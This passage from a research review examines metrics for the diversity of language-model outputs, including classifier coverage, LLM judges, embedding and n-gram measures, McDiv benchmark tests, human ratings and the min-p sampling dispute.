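B is the number of answers collected. The lighthouse stories would score (8 + 8)/(10 × 10), or 16%, regardless of where the second idea appears. For questions with a limited list of correct answers, such as countries in North America, the score is the share of the list that appears in the model's answers, if B is large enough.

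This removes the patience weights but not all dependence on order, because Liu and colleagues still build the classes one response at a time. Consider three stories:

- A keeper finds a letter (A).
- A keeper finds a letter from his drowned brother (B).
- A drowned brother comes to the keeper's door (C).

The classifier might match answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. The number of classes then depends on the order of the answers, because Liu and colleagues compare each new answer with the first member of each class. In the order A, B, C, B joins A's class but C starts a second. If B comes first, A and C both join its class. The quality total can change too, since only the first answer in each class counts towards it.

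Studies that use the same classifier also build classes in slightly different ways. For the order A, B, C, the NoveltyBench method compares C with either A or B at random, so it finds one or two classes with equal probability. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes comparing each response with all the earlier ones, which would put C in the same class as B. It isn't clear how often this happens in real data. As with the compression ratio, averaging over several shuffles would be an easy precaution.

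Another problem with diversity coverage is that many weak answers can score higher than fewer good ones. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers to each prompt in a test set drawn from NoveltyBench's ChatGPT conversations. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, gave 42.6 distinct answers with an average quality of 3.0 out of 10, for a coverage of 23.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 24.2 distinct answers with an average quality of 5.0, for a coverage of 20.8%. GPT-5.4 scored 21.1%. A person looking for one good idea would probably prefer the lower-scoring lists, so it helps that the paper also reports quality and the number of distinct answers separately.

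These coverage figures aren't comparable with distinct counts from NoveltyBench. Liu and colleagues told the models to list all the answers they could, so a model had its earlier answers in context and could avoid repeating them. When they asked for one answer at a time, the best single model's coverage was 18.5% rather than 23.8%.

### Asking a language model

A language model can also judge how varied the responses are. It can label the main idea of each response, and the researcher can then count the distinct labels or calculate an effective number from them. It can also rate the variety of the whole set directly. With either method, the model can follow instructions that would be hard to build into an embedding, such as the instruction in *RISE-RL* to ignore similarities that the prompt imposes.

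The result depends heavily on the judge's instructions. If the judge is told to label the theme of each lighthouse sentence, it may label all five "solitude interrupted", which gives an effective number of 1. If it is told to label the main event, the labels may be a letter, a ship, a radio message, a visitor and a bell, which gives an effective number of 5. Both sets of labels are accurate, so a study should print the judge's prompt and some sample labels alongside the final number, because readers need them to interpret it.

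A deeper objection is circularity. The judge learned from much the same text as the models it assesses, and often went through similar training afterwards. It may share their habits and see nothing odd in them. It may also pass over distinctions that matter to people but seldom appear in its training data. Comparing the judge with another language model doesn't solve this, because the two may have the same blind spots. (The same worry applies in a milder form to NoveltyBench, whose classifier learned from human labels but whose quality scale came from a reward model and GPT-4's ratings.)

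Different judges don't agree closely on how diverse a set of responses is. Chen and colleagues gave five language models 95 sets of ten responses, all written by a small Qwen model using SEPO, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.392 for the diversity of a set, compared with 0.654 for the novelty of single responses and 0.586 for their quality. All five judges gave the same diversity rating to only 5.3% of the sets, and for 61% of the sets their highest and lowest ratings differed by at least two points.

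Gemini 3 Flash, the main judge in the study, rated diversity on average 0.62 to 1.16 points higher than each of the other judges, which all came from OpenAI. Its agreement with them was 0.24 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.45 to 0.61 among the OpenAI judges. Without human ratings, it is impossible to tell whether Gemini is a poor judge of variety or the OpenAI models agree with one another because they have a common developer.

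This test probably makes the judges look worse than they would in most comparisons. All the sets came from one method, so they may have varied less than sets from several methods would, and small differences are harder to rank consistently. Chen and colleagues also note that the test can't show whether another judge would have ranked the methods in the same order.

### How far the measures agree

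Xu and Zhang applied both the NoveltyBench classifier and mean cosine similarity to the same outputs. They used four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and steered this thinking into one of 15 languages while keeping the answers in English. By both measures, answers varied least after thinking in English for the three Qwen models and after thinking in Malay for a DeepSeek model. The language that led to the most varied answers was the same by both measures for only one model. Qwen3-8B, for example, gave the most distinct answers by the classifier after thinking in Hebrew, but its answers had the lowest mean similarity after thinking in Occitan.

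Chen and colleagues made a larger comparison, using 58,090 responses in sets of about ten. Three small open models wrote the responses for four groups of tasks, with five sampling methods, including ordinary sampling, SEPO and repeated requests for a different answer. Gemini 3 Flash rated the diversity of each set. The embedding measure was the mean distance between responses. The n-gram measure was the share of words in a response that fall outside any run of L words that also appears in another response to the same prompt, averaged over L from 5 to 12.

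The table gives their results for diversity. The first column compares average scores for the 60 combinations of model, task and method. The second uses Kendall's τ to compare how two measures rank the five methods. τ is the share of pairs of methods that both measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last two columns compare the scores of individual sets, first across all prompts and then among the five methods' sets for the same prompt. All columns except the second give rank correlations.

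| Diversity | Averages | Ranking of methods (τ) | All sets | Sets for the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and embeddings | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Judge and n-grams | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Embeddings and n-grams | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the measures support the same conclusions about methods but aren't interchangeable for individual outputs. The first claim is slightly too strong for diversity. A τ of 0.60 to 0.65 means that two measures put about eight in ten pairs of methods in the same order. That is enough to identify a clearly better method, but the measures could rank two similar methods differently. For a single prompt, the correlation between the judge and n-grams is only 0.43, so they can often disagree about which set is more varied.

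Novelty is a separate quantity, which here means how much a single response differs from a reference set of ten that the same model produced by ordinary sampling. The embedding version uses the distance to the nearest of the ten. The first three columns work as before, except that the third now compares single responses. The last column compares the ten responses within one set.

| Novelty | Averages | Ranking of methods (τ) | All responses | Responses within one set |
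|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and embeddings | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Judge and n-grams | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Embeddings and n-grams | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.37 |

The values of τ are higher for methods than for diversity, but some of this agreement is automatic. The ordinary samples form the reference set, so every measure has to rank ordinary sampling last for novelty. This fixes the order of four of the ten pairs of methods. Without those pairs, the three values of τ fall to roughly 0.72, 0.42 and 0.25, and only the agreement between the judge and embeddings still looks strong.

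The low figures in the last column don't show that the measures agree less about novelty than about diversity within a prompt, because the novelty test is much harder. It compares ten responses from the same method, while the diversity test compares sets from five different methods, which often differ a lot. The low figures do mean that someone looking for the most original of ten responses shouldn't expect all three measures to rank the same one first.

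More data wouldn't remove these disagreements. When Chen and colleagues split the prompts in half at random, each measure gave nearly the same averages on both halves, with correlations of at least 0.969. The measures are consistent with themselves and differ from one another because they respond to different things. (This kind of consistency doesn't rule out a bias that affects all prompts, such as Gemini's generous ratings.)

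The n-gram measure, for example, gets close to its maximum once the judge's rating reaches 2 or 3 out of 5, while embedding distance keeps rising up to 5. The lighthouse set shows why. Its five sentences share one run of five words and nothing longer, so a third of each sentence counts as repeated when L is 5 and none of it does for higher values. The average is 0.96 out of 1, even though all five sentences tell the same story.

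## Tests on response sets whose variety is known

When two measures disagree about which set is more varied, their scores alone can't show which is right. Tevet and Berant proposed testing measures on sets with controlled variety. Guo and colleagues believe this was the first systematic evaluation of diversity in generated text.

To test a measure, researchers choose a parameter that should change the variety of a set, such as the sampling temperature, and generate response sets at different values of it. They then score each set with the measure and calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the scores and the parameter, which is 1 if the measure puts the sets in the same order as the parameter does and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

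Tevet and Berant used three English writing tasks that leave progressively more freedom: writing the last sentence of a five-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing a line of film dialogue from its first three words. They left out summarising and translation because variety isn't necessarily desirable in those tasks.

In Tevet and Berant's decoding test, the parameter is temperature and a language model writes the responses. For each task, they generated 1,000 sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. They evaluated the sets in samples of 200. For one sample, they also paid people to rate each set's diversity from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set.

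In the content test, people wrote the responses, and the variety parameter had only two values, high and low. A paid worker wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content and structure, then chose one and rewrote it in five different forms with the same meaning. Other workers rated the resulting 100 varied and 100 uniform sets per task.

The table shows the correlations for both tests. Three of the measures use BERT, a language model from 2018, or a close variant of it. Sentence-BERT takes the cosine between sentence embeddings, BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual words, and BERT-STS was trained on people's ratings of how similar two sentences are.

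| Measure | Decoding: endings | Decoding: replies | Decoding: dialogue | Content: endings | Content: replies | Content: dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| N-gram cosine | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| BERT-STS | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
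| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The two halves of the table use different scales. When the parameter has two equally common values and no scores tie, even a measure that separates the two groups perfectly has a correlation of only 0.87. The human ratings of story endings, at 0.85, are therefore close to the maximum.

### What the temperature test measures

Distinct n-grams had the highest or joint highest correlation with temperature on all three tasks, and people's judgments correlated less. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature changes the form of the text more than its content.

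The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the scores. On the replies, n-gram cosine was already high at low temperatures and had little room to rise, whereas the human ratings rose more steadily. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was 0.60 for n-gram cosine and 0.77 for the human ratings. When people compared two sets side by side instead of rating them one at a time, their judgements correlated with the difference in temperature at 0.87 to 0.89, about as well as any automatic measure.

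Temperature also changes quality. In one story, a man smells burning, sees a fire next door and calls the authorities. At a temperature of 0.25, most of the ten endings were "It was a fire." At 1.1, they included "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." Such nonsense contains new word combinations, so it raises the share of distinct n-grams without adding a usable idea.

Other sampling settings are even less reliable than temperature for controlling how varied a response set is. Top-k sampling limits each draw to the k most likely tokens. On story endings, the correlation between k and distinct n-grams was only 0.20, compared with 0.69 for top-p and 0.76 for temperature.

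### McDiv and its harder half

The content test is more useful for choosing a measure of ideas. N-gram scores did much worse than people on all three tasks, and Sentence-BERT came closest to people overall. The n-gram scores were still well above zero, even though the workers tried to vary their wording in both kinds of set. People who reword one sentence five times tend to reuse some of its words, so the uniform sets also had less variety in form.

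Tevet and Berant then collected a larger dataset, McDiv, in the same way. It contains about 6,000 sets, 2,000 for each task. On McDiv, distinct n-grams had correlations of 0.48 to 0.53, which means that a varied set outscored a uniform one in roughly four out of five comparisons.

To remove this clue, they selected a subset of about 3,000 sets, called McDiv nuggets. They sorted the sets by their share of distinct n-grams, divided the list into groups of 40, and took equal numbers of varied and uniform sets from each group. If a group contained 35 varied sets and five uniform ones, for example, they could keep at most five of each. In the resulting subset, the correlation between a set's share of distinct n-grams and its label as varied or uniform falls to zero.

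Every neural measure also did worse on the nuggets. Sentence-BERT fell from 0.75 to 0.63 on story endings, from 0.68 to 0.53 on replies and from 0.80 to 0.73 on dialogue, which suggests that some of its earlier success came from differences in wording. The selection balances only one measure of form, so it doesn't fully control for form. N-gram cosine still had a correlation of 0.22 on the dialogue task, and the procedure doesn't control sentence structure.

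People rated 200 random sets from the nuggets for each task. On replies, their ratings had a correlation of 0.70, against 0.60 for Sentence-BERT on the same sets. This means people scored a varied set above a uniform one in about 90% of comparisons, and Sentence-BERT did so in about 85%. People were also ahead on endings (0.78 against 0.68) and on dialogue (0.84 against 0.75), so their advantage is probably real, although with 200 sets the gap on any one task could be partly luck.

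Sentence-BERT dates from 2019, so these figures don't show how a newer embedding model would compare with people. Later studies have mostly used Tevet and Berant's human ratings as the target instead of the instructions to writers. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) uses a classifier that labels pairs of sentences by whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. A diversity score based on these labels and the classifier's confidence in them correlated at 0.64 with the ratings from the content test and 0.41 with those from the decoding test. A score based on the number of pairs labelled "neither" had the highest correlation on the decoding test, at 0.69.

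*PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) uses the decoding sets to test a measure based on distances between embeddings. The basic version of the software links all the responses into one network with the smallest possible total length, then adds up the squared lengths of the links and divides by four. In the earlier example of the letter, the knock and the drunk architect, with embeddings of length 1, the squared lengths are 0.2 and 1.6, so the score is 0.45. An exact copy of a response adds a link of length zero and leaves the score unchanged. Ba and colleagues describe the measure as competitive with the alternatives they tested, which for these sets were three other embedding-based scores.

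### Asking people to rate diversity

In Tevet and Berant's pilot studies, graduate students in language processing tended to give low diversity scores to sets that were varied but badly written. To counter this, Tevet and Berant asked the paid workers to rate the quality of the first response, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. They don't report how well this worked. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that the same bias may have affected its own human ratings.

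The students also found it hard to judge more than ten responses at once. This limits how far human ratings can check the larger sets that some studies use, such as the 50 responses per prompt that Jiang and colleagues collected. Splitting a large set into groups of ten would hide some repetition from the raters, because a phrase that occurs in 6% of responses would usually appear at most once in a group.

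Rating whole sets worked better than rating pairs. On replies in the decoding test, people's ratings of whole sets had a correlation of 0.81 with temperature, compared with 0.74 for the average of their similarity ratings for each pair. The comparison is slightly unfair because Tevet and Berant used only five responses per set for the pairwise ratings to save money. Even so, the pairwise ratings cost $1,120 for 200 sets, while the whole-set ratings cost $360.

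Tevet and Berant also asked people about form and content separately. Answers to the content question correlated with the label at 0.84, 0.67 and 0.75 on the three tasks, almost the same as answers to the general question about diversity. Answers to the form question correlated at 0.35, 0.56 and 0.40. They cite these lower figures as confirmation that the two kinds of set were similar in form. But if the sets were similar in form and people could judge form separately, the correlations should be near zero.

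Some of the excess reflects real differences in wording, since distinct n-grams also had correlations with the label of 0.57, 0.34 and 0.33 on these sets. But on replies, the form ratings followed the label much more closely than the n-gram score did. People apparently see more varied wording in a set with five different ideas, even when told to consider only the wording. Tevet and Berant conclude that people can't evaluate separate aspects of diversity effectively.

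They used 200 sets and ten ratings per set, the smallest numbers at which the results became stable. A study with three raters and 30 sets is therefore likely to produce noisy scores, unless the differences between its models are large.

### A test with labels from a language model

Human ratings are expensive, and Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) replaced most of them with ratings from GPT-4o in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*. Three language models each wrote four sentences for every group of a few words, such as "dog", "throw", "frisbee" and "catch". Each had to be a sensible everyday sentence that included all the words in the group.

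The researchers then replaced some sentences in these sets with paraphrases of others, so that a set of four sentences contained only two or three separate ideas. They also made three kinds of low-quality set. In the first, the models wrote grammatical nonsense, such as a dog that throws a party for frisbees. In the second, software shuffled the nouns and pronouns within each original sentence, and in the third it shuffled all the words.

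GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged its ratings over five runs. They used separate ratings because GPT-4o, when asked to choose the more diverse of two sets, had chosen the second 87% of the time, even after they swapped the sets at random. They discarded pairs whose average ratings differed by less than 0.5. A measure's accuracy is the share of the remaining pairs in which its ranking matches GPT-4o's.

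The table gives the accuracies for sets generated by GPT-4-turbo. This version of the Vendi Score gives more weight to rare kinds of sentence. Chamfer distance is the average distance from each sentence's embedding to its nearest neighbour in the set.

| Measure | Fluent sets | Corrupted sets | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU (up to 3-grams) | 73.5% | 27.6% | 48.4% |
| Distinct 4-grams | 61.7% | 65.9% | 64.0% |
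| Mean cosine of embeddings | 72.3% | 80.7% | 76.9% |
| Chamfer distance | 80.2% | 80.8% | 80.6% |
| Vendi Score of embeddings | 80.2% | 81.1% | 80.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that content measures consistently outperform form measures and recommend using them. This is clearly true for the full mixture of sets, but most of Self-BLEU's disadvantage comes from the corrupted ones. On fluent sets by GPT-4-turbo, Self-BLEU was about as accurate as the mean cosine. On those by the other two models, the mean cosine was more accurate by 3 and 8 points. On a second dataset, where the task is to explain why a statement makes no sense, Self-BLEU nearly matched the best content measure, at 77.3% against 77.4%.

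An accuracy of 27.6% is much worse than guessing, and the average scores may explain why. Shuffling every word in a sentence breaks up the word sequences it shares with other sentences, so diversity by Self-BLEU rose from 79.5 to 96.8 out of 100. Diversity by mean cosine barely moved, from 26.8 to 27.6, perhaps because the embeddings depend more on which words a sentence contains than on their order. Of the three corrupted kinds, the grammatical nonsense was the most diverse by mean cosine and the least diverse by Self-BLEU. If GPT-4o also rated it the most diverse, Self-BLEU would have ranked most pairs in the opposite order. This weakness matters little when comparing current chatbots, because they rarely produce scrambled sentences.

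The labels for the corrupted sets also haven't been checked against human judgments. Five people with linguistic training compared 70 pairs of fluent sets and agreed with GPT-4o 80.6% of the time on average. Agreement among the five was moderate, with a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If they chose the first and second set about equally often, two people agreed on roughly 73% of pairs, so GPT-4o agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other. That supports using GPT-4o to label fluent text. For the corrupted sets, GPT-4o was instructed to take common sense into account, and nobody tested whether people would rank scrambled sentences the same way.

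The paraphrased sets need no labels from GPT-4o, because the number of separate ideas is known. Chamfer distance averaged 20.1 for the original sets, 12.4 when one sentence had a paraphrase, 3.1 for two pairs of paraphrases, and 9.5 for three versions of one sentence plus a different sentence. The last two kinds of set score differently even though both contain two ideas. In the two-pair sets, every sentence has a close paraphrase, so all the nearest-neighbour distances are tiny, while in the other sets the different sentence is far from its nearest neighbour. Zhang and colleagues use the two-pair sets, the most favourable case for Chamfer distance, to illustrate how well it separates original from paraphrased sets.

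### Predicting each response from the others

In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Matthew Khoriaty, David Williams-King and Shi Feng test a measure that needs no embeddings or labels. A language model reads the responses one after another, and the researchers record how hard each one is to predict from those before it. After four sentences about an old keeper, a fifth should be much easier to predict.

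The unit is the bit. Text to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, text with a probability of 1/4 costs two bits, and so on. For the k-th response r_k, the cost per byte is

a_k = −log₂ P(r_k | prompt and earlier responses) / bytes in r_k

The last of these values, aₙ, is the cost of a response when the model has already read all the others. Random characters would also have a high aₙ, since nothing helps to predict them. The researchers therefore multiply it by a coherence term, C, which uses the average cost per byte, h, of the responses when the model reads each one alone after the prompt:

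C = 2^(−h)

D_Caₙ = C × aₙ

Suppose five responses take an average of 1.2 bits per byte to encode when each is read alone, so C is 0.44. If the last one still takes 1.1 bits per byte after the others, the score is 0.48. If the others reduce this to 0.4, the score is 0.17. The result depends on the order of the responses, so the software averages aₙ over many shuffles (50 in the McDiv tests).

Khoriaty and colleagues first tried the score on artificial sets of ten responses, with two scoring models.

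| Type of set | Score with GPT-2 | Score with Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| One idea, paraphrased | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Several coherent forms (recipe, poem, code) | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Several forms with scrambled words | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Mixture of coherent and incoherent responses | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The score correctly ranked sets with several forms above sets with one idea, and it gave noise a low value. But the mixture of coherent and incoherent responses scored highest with both models, which the researchers hadn't intended. The coherent responses keep C fairly high, while the incoherent ones keep aₙ high. With the stronger model, even scrambled text scored above coherent text. In another experiment, the researchers varied the number of forms from one to ten in sets of 20 short pieces about rain. The total bits for the last response rose with every added form,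 from 9.3 to 77.8.

The next table gives the correlations on McDiv, with Qwen2.5-3B as the scoring model.

| Measure | McDiv: endings | McDiv: replies | McDiv: dialogue | Nuggets: endings | Nuggets: replies | Nuggets: dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D_Caₙ | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| C alone | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
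| Sentence-BERT | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The paper's abstract gives the result for dialogue, where the score does best. With the best possible cut-off, it correctly classified 84.6% of those sets as varied or uniform, compared with 89.7% for Sentence-BERT. On endings and replies in the full dataset, it did no better than counting distinct n-grams. On the nuggets it clearly detected variety that n-gram counts miss, but it trailed Sentence-BERT on every task.

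These figures may slightly overstate how well the formula works, because Khoriaty and colleagues chose it after seeing how several candidates performed on the whole benchmark. A later experiment with the same formula gives independent support. The average score fell from 0.48 for the raw version of OLMo 2 7B to 0.28 for the finished assistant, and measures based on words and embeddings also fell. But the true variety of those outputs is unknown, so the experiment shows only that the measures agree.

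Results were worse with a larger scoring model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 11 of 12 comparisons with high and low labels, though the researchers call this preliminary because they didn't repeat the run after fixing a bug. The score also depends on the number of responses, because more examples make the last one easier to predict. Comparisons therefore need sets of equal size.

### A confound in the nuggets

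While testing the score, Khoriaty and colleagues found an unexpected difference between uniform and varied sets. They measured how predictable the first response was from the prompt alone, which can't reflect the variety of a set because the scoring model hasn't yet read any other response. Yet for story endings, the first response was less predictable in uniform sets, at 1.15 bits per byte, than in varied ones, at 0.98. The difference remained when they compared responses of similar length, except among the longest.

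Their explanation is that workers tended to pick their more specific or dramatic endings to reword. In one uniform set, about a basketball team that has just tied the game, the first ending is "He scored winner", at 1.78 bits per byte. A typical ending from a varied set, about a restaurant owner who fires a careless cook, was at 0.78 bits per byte.

The rewording itself could also be responsible. Someone who has to express the same thought in five ways will soon run out of natural phrasing, and "He scored winner" sounds more like strained wording than a dramatic ending. The selection of the nuggets would strengthen the effect, because it favours uniform sets with an unusually high share of distinct n-grams. Consistent with this, the correlation between C alone and the label for endings is 0.25 in the nuggets and 0.17 in the full dataset. Comparing each chosen ending with its own rewordings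 would show which explanation is right.

The confound makes D_Caₙ less accurate in one way and more accurate in another, because unusual wording raises aₙ for the uniform sets but also lowers their C. On the nuggets endings, aₙ alone has a correlation of 0.12, and multiplying it by C raises this to 0.32. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that C helps partly because of the confound, and they expect aₙ to account for most of the score's accuracy on data without it.

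### Limits of the test design

Tevet and Berant labeled each set in the content test according to the instructions they gave the workers. If a worker tried to write five different replies but produced three versions of one joke, the set is still labeled as varied, and a measure that correctly gives it a low score loses accuracy. Some of the apparent errors in the human ratings of replies, where the correlation was 0.63, may therefore be errors in the labels.

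The content test also compares extremes, sets of five different ideas and sets of one idea in five wordings. Most sets from language models fall in between. A measure could separate the extremes well and still fail to distinguish a model that produces four ideas in ten tries from one that produces three. The commonsense sets with two or three separate ideas are closer to this case, but they have only four sentences each.

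The tests are also limited by their short responses, which are mostly single sentences in sets of four, five or ten. The results don't show how a measure behaves on 50 stories of several hundred words, where differences in length distort many n-gram scores and some embedding models cut off the end of the text.

The largest gap is repetition across prompts, because each labelled set contains responses to only one prompt. Neither Tevet and Berant nor Zhang and colleagues included the compression ratio, the self-repetition score or the template rate in their comparisons, though researchers often apply these measures to responses to many different prompts. A similar test for stock phrases would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could add the same opening to 5%, 20% or 50% of human answers to several hundred unrelated prompts and see which measures rise with the share. Repeated ideas would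 be harder to plant, since a writer would have to work the same thought into answers on unrelated subjects.

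## Whether readers find the same outputs repetitive

Sets of texts written to be deliberately varied can show whether a measure detects that variety, but not whether people find a model's ordinary output repetitive. Researchers have asked readers about repetitiveness in several ways, and the answers aren't interchangeable.

An editor who sees all five lighthouse sentences can judge whether the set is varied. If she sees only the sentence about the radio, she can still judge whether it seems formulaic. Whether she recognises it, though, depends on what else she has read. A colleague who uses the same model every day might recognise it at once.

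### Ratings of story sets

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (October 2026), Zahra Solati Dehkordi and Vasileios Lampos used human readers to compare three methods of training Llama 3.1 8B: DQO, from *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*; DDPO, which begins by training the model on human-written stories; and DivLM, their own method. Each trained model wrote five stories for each of 30 prompts. Three people read every set of five and rated its quality and its diversity from 1 to 5.

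The table shows these ratings beside two automatic scores from a larger test of ten stories for each of 100 prompts. For the label score, a language model assigns each story a genre, a style and a tone, and lists its named entities, such as characters. The score is high if the categories are evenly spread and the names rarely recur. The other score, in the last column, is the average distance between the stories' embeddings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

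| Method | Readers: quality | Readers: diversity | Label score | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 | 0.380 | 0.135 |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 | 0.638 | 0.236 |
| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 | 0.705 | 0.226 |

The readers' ratings and the label score rank the methods in the same order, with DivLM first and DQO last. Cosine distance instead puts DDPO slightly ahead of DivLM, a lead that held on average when the researchers repeated the automatic evaluation five times. The readers rated DivLM almost a full point higher than DDPO. DivLM's lead on the label score proves little by itself, because the researchers trained DivLM to raise that score, so the readers' ratings are a useful independent check.

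The label score and the readers' ratings put DQO, DDPO and DivLM in the same order but disagree widely about where DDPO falls between the other two. DDPO is 79% of the way from DQO to DivLM on the label score, but only 12% of the way in the readers' ratings. If the ratings had followed the label score, DDPO would have received about 3.65 for diversity instead of 2.95.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suspect that the poor quality of DDPO's stories explains this. By the automatic checks, fewer than 2% of the stories were complete, and 60% contained remarks outside the story, such as comments to the user. Readers may hesitate to call a set of poor stories diverse, even if the stories differ. This explanation is plausible, particularly because Tevet and Berant found the same bias in their pilot studies.

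Another explanation is that unfinished stories give readers less to compare. Two stories that stop before anything is resolved can't differ in their endings, but their embeddings may still be far apart because their settings and vocabulary differ. Showing readers only the first 200 words of every story would help separate the two explanations, because if DDPO's rating stayed low, missing endings couldn't be the reason.

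The readers' ranking of DQO and DDPO is itself uncertain, because their diversity ratings differ by only 0.13. If the average ratings of a method's 30 sets had a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error of the method's overall score would also be 0.13. DivLM's lead is much too large for an error of that size to change its rank.

A further experiment suggests that embedding distance can rise without an increase in the kinds of variety that the labels measure. The researchers trained a version of DivLM to increase cosine distance directly. The distance rose to 0.230, but the style variety score fell to 0.237, below the original Llama model's 0.291. No readers rated this version, so its stories may have varied in some way that genre, style, tone and names don't cover.

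### The min-p ratings

Min-p sampling discards every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. Nguyen and colleagues, in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), claimed that it produces better and more varied text than top-p sampling. As part of their evidence, they showed people three outputs for each combination of settings and asked them to rate quality and diversity from 1 to 10. They used temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, with a stricter and a looser cut-off at each. They reported that min-p scored consistently higher than top-p and that the difference was statistically significant.

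Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the published ratings and disagreed. They found that the original paper had left out a third of the scores, which were the participants' ratings of basic sampling, a method with no cut-off. The original test also pooled all the settings, including a top-p of 0.1, which confines each draw to very few tokens and pulled down top-p's average. Nguyen and colleagues later replaced that setting in a new study.

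The reanalysis looked only at the looser cut-off and compared min-p with each rival separately. These are the p-values for diversity, from 53 participants:

| Temperature | Min-p above basic sampling | Min-p above top-p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.201 | 0.195 |

Six more tests for quality brought the total to twelve. Running more tests makes it more likely that some will give a low p-value by chance, so Schaeffer and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests and gives 0.0042 here. Only one p-value fell below this threshold, in the quality comparison with basic sampling at a temperature of 3.

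This is enough to reject the claim that min-p was better across all settings, but not to show that it has no effect on perceived diversity. Min-p's average rating was higher in all twelve comparisons, though the comparisons aren't independent, because several share the same raters and the same min-p ratings. If the correction covered only the six diversity tests, the threshold would be 0.0083, and min-p's advantage over top-p at a temperature of 1 would be statistically significant. Min-p may still have a small benefit, but there are too few ratings to establish one.

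Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human study, which used new participants, settings and instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p did better than the other methods mainly at settings where all the methods scored worse than elsewhere. Someone who wants the best and most varied stories would avoid those settings. Schaeffer and colleagues also report that one of min-p's averages is given as 7.80 in the paper but should be 5.80 according to the data.

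The second study also replaced the three short paragraphs with one complete story. If participants saw only one story for each setting, their diversity ratings must describe variety within a story rather than variety between samples.

The reanalysis bears on how to reduce sameness. Jiang and colleagues found that responses remained similar under min-p sampling and concluded that the solution is to change training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this result may only show that min-p doesn't increase diversity.

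### Marking repetition in a single text

For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib and colleagues hired three professional copy-editors to read news articles and short answers to search queries. People wrote some of the articles and language models wrote others, in some cases with instructions to avoid sounding like a language model. The editors first decided whether each text was slop overall, then highlighted the passages at fault and gave each passage one or more of seven codes. One code, Structure, covers both repetition and templated writing.

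Editors applied this code to repetition within a text. All three marked an article that twice told readers about a "secret code" near the sell-by date. They would have much less to highlight in an article that repeated nothing internally but followed the same plan as fifty others from the same model. Because the code combines repetition with templated writing, the results also can't show whether an editor had noticed one or the other.

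The editors often highlighted the same passages. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of highlighted passages overlapped with the other editor's. They agreed much less about what was wrong. For the code Structure, the most frequent of the seven, kappa was 0.13, not far above chance. AC1, an alternative statistic that is less sensitive to how common a code is, was 0.15, the lowest of the seven. Perhaps almost any long text contains something an editor could call repetitive, so each editor has to decide how much repetition is a problem.

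The editors agreed even less on whether a text was slop, with kappas between −0.12 and 0.11 for the three pairs. Shaib and colleagues expected some disagreement because they consider the judgement partly subjective. Repetition seemed to matter more in some genres than in others. Structural and factual faults were the strongest predictors of the slop label in the short answers. In the news articles, coherence, tone, density, relevance and bias were significant predictors, but structure was not.

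The study tests whether automatic measures predict the overall slop label, not whether repetition scores match the passages that editors marked as repetitive. It reports AUROC, the chance that a text labelled as slop gets a higher score than one that isn't, so guessing gives 0.5. A set of grammatical features, such as how deeply clauses nest and how often the passive occurs, predicted the label best, reaching 0.64 with one statistical model and 0.68 with another. A set that included the usual scores for repetition and templates did worse. The editors hardly agreed on the label, so no measure could have predicted it very well.

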